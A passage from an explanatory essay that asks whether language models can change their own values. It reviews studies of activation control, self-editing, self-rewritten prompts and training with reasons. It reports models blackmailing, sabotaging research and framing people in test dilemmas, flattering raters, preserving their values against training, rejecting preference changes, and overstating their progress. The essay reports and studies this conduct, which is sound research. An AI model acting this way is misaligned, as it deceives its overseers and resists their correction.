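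The theorems also don't cover ordinary learning. Everitt and colleagues treat an agent that learns from reward as following one fixed policy, which already specifies how its behaviour will change with experience. If Ruth started seeking out olives after many good dinners, she wouldn't have modified herself in their sense, so their result gives no reason to expect her to resist the change.

Language models such as Claude differ from both people and the formal agents. Byrnes argues that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human writing, whereas a brain-like agent would get its goals from reward. He therefore thinks we can't predict how one will behave from how the other does. But developers also train language models with rewards based on human ratings. Carroll and colleagues argue that this training can teach a model to win over its raters, for example by flattering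 them.

A language model doesn't normally edit its own parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Its developers change them during training, partly based on the model's answers. To keep or change its own values, a model would therefore have to rely mainly on its answers, which researchers can observe.

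## Experiments with language models

A brain-like agent would keep learning for as long as it ran. Every olive Ruth eats can slightly change the learned value of olives, whether or not she intends it. A language model's weights (its parameters) usually stay fixed while people use it, which corresponds to a learning rate of zero in Ruth's update rule. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) therefore call such models "powerful but static" in *Self-Adapting Language Models*.

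A model's behaviour can change within a conversation without any change to its weights, because it computes each new word from all the text so far. If a user gives it a good argument for preferring some task, the argument can affect the rest of its answers. The effect outlasts the conversation only if someone stores the text and gives it to the model again, or trains the model on it.

### Thinking about aquariums on request

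Researchers can look for changes that a model makes to its own internal activity without any training. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, and particular patterns of activations go with particular concepts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, asked nine Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums.

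In all of the models, the pattern for the named concept was stronger than the patterns for unrelated words. When the models were told not to think about the concept, its pattern was weaker but still present in most of them. People told not to think of a white bear similarly tend to think of one. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums strengthened the pattern about as much as asking the model to think about them. Just mentioning aquariums, in a remark such as "I often think about aquariums", had a much weaker effect or none, so the word's presence in the prompt doesn't explain the result.

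*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) repeated the task with 25 open-weight models. All of them could strengthen a concept on request, and nearly all could adjust its strength when asked to think about it at an intensity from 1 to 4. The models could generally concentrate the concept at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, but none could confine it to a chosen layer.

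Kowalski and colleagues combined six such measures into a score from 0 (no control) to 1 (perfect control). The models' scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538. Newer models often scored lower than older ones from the same family, and the best score went to Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and much less capable than many of the others. Nobody had trained these models to control their activations. In two models tested at several stages of training, the score rose from about 0.1–0.2 early on to about 0.4 at the end.

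This resembles Ruth picturing a terrace in Greece while she chews, because the model keeps an extra concept in its activations for as long as the instruction applies. The researchers chose the concept each time, and they measured how strongly the model represented aquariums, which doesn't show whether it came to value them.

### Raising a score without knowing what it measures

A harder test is to give a model feedback on its activations and see whether it can learn to change them. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted the brain-feedback method for this in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They showed models up to 256 sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1 according to the activations it produced, and then asked the models to imitate one of the labels. The models' activations shifted in the requested direction, but much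 less when the researchers supplied the sentence than when the models wrote their own.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that a model could pass this test without access to its own activations. If the sentences labelled 1 are mostly about helping people, the model only has to write more sentences about helping people. Their design is closer to Shibata's experiment, in which people enlarged a disc without knowing what it measured. They had the model repeat one fixed sentence 50 times, gave it a score after each repetition, and told it to make the score as high as possible. Because the words stayed the same, the model could succeed only by processing them differently.

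Four models showed no reliable control. In one set of tests, the score depended on how positive the sentence seemed from the model's activations. The activations drifted towards positive when positivity raised the score, but also when it lowered the score and when scores were random. Researchers running only the first condition might have concluded that the models had learned to control their activations.

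Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested both explanations. They first let five models write their own sentences, and two moved their scores considerably, by 24 and 11 points on a 100-point scale. But the scores moved by similar amounts when one model wrote the sentences and the researchers measured another model's activations. The models writing the sentences had evidently worked out what kind of sentence scored well, which a different model can do too.

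Baldelli and colleagues then kept the sentence the same for ten models. They subtracted the change seen with random scores, then compared sessions in which the model had to raise the score with sessions in which it had to lower it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that real feedback raised the score by 3 points when the model was trying to raise it and by 2 points when it was trying to lower it. Only the 1-point difference would count as control, because the other 2 points appeared whatever the model was trying to do. By this measure, seven models had no control and the other three had a little, at most about 2 points. Telling the models how the researchers calculated the score rarely helped.

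So models can easily strengthen a concept that someone names, but they can hardly find an unnamed target by trial and error. The comparison with people is somewhat unfair. Ji-An and colleagues point out that training people with brain feedback usually takes hours or days, long enough for connections between neurons to change, whereas the models' weights were fixed, so they couldn't improve through practice in this way.

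### Writing one's own study notes

Zweiger and colleagues let a model's output change its weights. In their system, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes notes listing its implications. A standard training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to fit the notes. The researchers ask the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. They reward the model for notes that lead to better answers, so it learns to write more notes like those.

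The table shows what percentage of questions the model answered correctly, first when it studied one passage at a time and then when it studied 200 together.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before learning to write better ones | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
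| The passage and its own notes, after learning to write better ones | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model learned almost nothing it could use later from reading the passage alone, but its own notes helped a good deal. In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on the examples in visual puzzles, for instance by rotating the examples or changing the learning rate. Its choices led to a correct answer 20% of the time at first and 72.5% of the time after it had learned from the results. The test used only eight new puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right training. With settings designed by people, the model solved all eight.

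These changes are in the weights, so they persist after the conversation ends, but they wear off as the model learns other things. When Zweiger and colleagues had the model learn one passage after another, its answers about the earlier passages gradually got worse.

The model chose its notes and settings, but the researchers chose what it should learn and what earned a reward. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), which follows up this work, points out that a model could in principle modify itself with any code, including code that gathers new data. In both studies, the model could produce only training text and settings. Zweiger and colleagues suggest also letting a model write its own test questions, which would give it more say over what counts as success, although they have factual learning in mind.

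SEAL taught its models facts and puzzle-solving, but Ruth doesn't need more facts about olives. In Byrnes's account, reading facts about a thing barely changes its learned value for a person. Language models don't separate facts from values in this way, because training on text adjusts the same weights that determine how they act. Training on text alone might therefore change a model's choices much more than reading changes a person's tastes.

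### Training with reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence that it can. The paper describes work at Anthropic on a problem in older Claude models, which sometimes used blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to reach a goal in fictional dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations very like those in the tests. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour only to 15%. They then generated new examples in which the AI also discussed its ethics and values, and training on these reduced the rate to about 3%. The AI did the right thing in both sets of examples, so most of the improvement came from something other than showing the right action.

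In another kind of example, a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens of these examples (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI itself faced temptation. Claude drafted the advice and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

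The reasons may not have caused the improvement. The rewritten answers may also have been more careful or consistent than the drafts, and Kutasov and colleagues stress the quality of the data. But in another experiment they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. This material contained no demonstrations of how to answer a user and wasn't written to target the tests, yet the model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

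How far such a change spreads depends on the training. Examples that closely resembled the tests improved the model's test results but not its behaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such examples, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The model trained on advice did better in the audits. People might also change only in the setting where they practised. Ruth, for example, might learn to eat olives cheerfully at her in-laws' table and still refuse them everywhere else.

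### Training with an excuse

The framing of a training example can also limit its later effect on a model. Training a model on computer code with hidden security flaws can make it behave badly in ways unrelated to code. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers countered this by telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant. When they later removed that instruction, the model rarely misbehaved.

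The model had still learned the bad behaviour. The instruction "You are evil" easily brought it back, and an instruction that merely mentioned writing insecure code did so to some degree. The framing seems to have affected which circumstances bring out the behaviour. One could describe this as credit assignment, in which training attributes the flawed code to the instruction and leaves the model's ordinary character mostly unchanged. This loosely resembles the way Balleine's rats learned the value of food separately for each bodily state.

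If Ruth worked this way, what she told herself while eating would matter a great deal. If she thought "I'm only eating this to be polite", her reason for eating the olive would apply only at her in-laws' table. But the rule that fits a language model may not fit her, since nobody has shown that people's pleasure in food follows it.

Developers chose the aim in all of these experiments. Claude wrote much of the text in *Teaching Claude Why*, but it worked from scenarios and a constitution that Anthropic provided. Models don't always go along with such aims. Ji-An and colleagues mention findings that models sometimes acted to preserve their existing values during training, as theories of goal preservation predict.

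### Asking a model to make itself happier

There seems to be no published experiment in which a model picks one of its own preferences and changes it by training. The closest is *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), which let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives at the start of every conversation. Rewriting the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and deleting the prompt would return the model to its previous state.

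Each model began with an empty prompt. It wrote a draft prompt, held test conversations with a copy of itself that followed the draft, and then adopted the draft, wrote another or declared that it had finished. Stroganov ran this process 54 times, nine times for each model. He gave the model no goal in a third of the runs, asked it for a better version of itself in another third, and asked it to make itself happier in the rest.

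None of the models set out to become happier when they had no goal, but when Stroganov asked them to, they went about it in very different ways. One run with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with the eight-word prompt "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." GPT-5.1 kept giving itself permission to feel glad or to stop worrying, and one of its prompts grew to about 2,800 words. Gemini 3 Pro invented a series of characters, such as a weaver and a gardener, and each found fault with the one before. GPT-4o began by writing that as an AI it did not experience emotions in the human sense, but by the twentieth version it was writing about deep joy and the dance of existence.

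Stroganov measured what the prompts said and had no measure of happiness apart from the models' own words, so that result doesn't show that a model made itself happier. A check on the runs that aimed at a better version gives another reason for doubt. He had a judge compare answers written under the old and new prompts for 20 of GPT-4o's revisions, without knowing which was which. The judge couldn't reliably tell the answers apart for any of the 20, even though GPT-4o had described its revisions as remarkable progress. In one run, GPT-4o produced 101 versions without declaring that it had finished. The two Claude models always stopped by themselves, usually after a few versions.

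The models also changed less than they were free to. All six named honesty, clarity and curiosity as values in most of their runs, usually from the first draft. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. The models seem mainly to have written down what their developers had already trained into them. All six dated from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

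Training a model to identify with its preferences may make it less likely to accept a change to them. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models on 1,200 short dialogues that defined what the word "I" referred to. In one version, "I" referred to the model's preferences, so changing them would result in a different individual. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgments. The researchers then described a maintainer who proposed to replace the model's preferences with a different set, without harming its work. After training on this version, the models' rejection rate was on average 24 percentage points higher than before.

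Hao and Ho also trained models to identify with their weights, their goal, their model family or the process currently running. In 14 of 20 comparisons, models became more willing to give up the parts they had not learned to identify with, so the training didn't simply make them more protective of themselves in general. Models that identified with their preferences approved of being shut down 84% of the time if an identical copy would take over, compared with 47% for models without the training.

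The agents in the formal analyses judged a change to their goals by its outcomes. In these experiments, a description of the model's identity was enough to change its answer. However, every choice was hypothetical, and a model that has learned from human writing might be giving the answer that a character fitting that description would probably give.

### Whether models have preferences to change

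All this assumes that a model has fairly stable preferences, which can be tested by changing details that shouldn't matter. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports such tests with 30 models, which chose between a short-term and a long-term option. Replacing the labels "a" and "b" with "x" and "y" made almost no difference to most models at some time horizons. At others, several families of models became less consistent, and the order of the options also affected their choices. Describing the situation differently moved some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points but barely affected others.

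A model can therefore be consistent in one respect and erratic in another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that, in choices that involve risk, choosing coherently based on an option's economic content is distinct from ignoring features that have no economic relevance.

It is also unclear how well a model's stated preferences predict its choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that this depends heavily on how researchers ask. When models could answer that they had no preference between two values, the preferences they did state matched their later choices much better, presumably because they no longer had to pick a value when they had little or no preference. But when they could also answer "depends" in the specific scenarios, many consistently did, and the correlation between stated preferences and choices fell to around zero or below.

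*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) criticises most earlier studies for asking models what they would prefer when their answers had no consequences. In its own experiments, 20 models from ten companies had to carry out the tasks they picked. All of them had similar preferences among questions and among tasks from various occupations. Developers train models on much of the same human writing, which might explain the similarity.

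Requiring a model to do the task it chooses is a better test of choice, but it doesn't show that the model likes the task. We can't know that a model loses anything by getting the wrong task unless we already know that it enjoys some tasks more than others.

Models' reports about themselves are weak evidence on that point. Lindsey tested such reports by inserting the activation pattern for a concept into a model and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of the same ability in an open-weight model. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reproduced the detection, but the models often named the wrong concept. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether even a model that detects the insertion correctly is representing its own state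 or only responding to something irregular.

So models can sometimes report a disturbance that researchers introduced. Lindsey does not claim that this shows subjective experience, and nobody has a comparable way to insert a dislike and check that the model feels it. Researchers can compare what a rat works for with the face it makes when the food arrives, but a language model's choices and its descriptions of enjoyment are both text that developers have trained it to produce.
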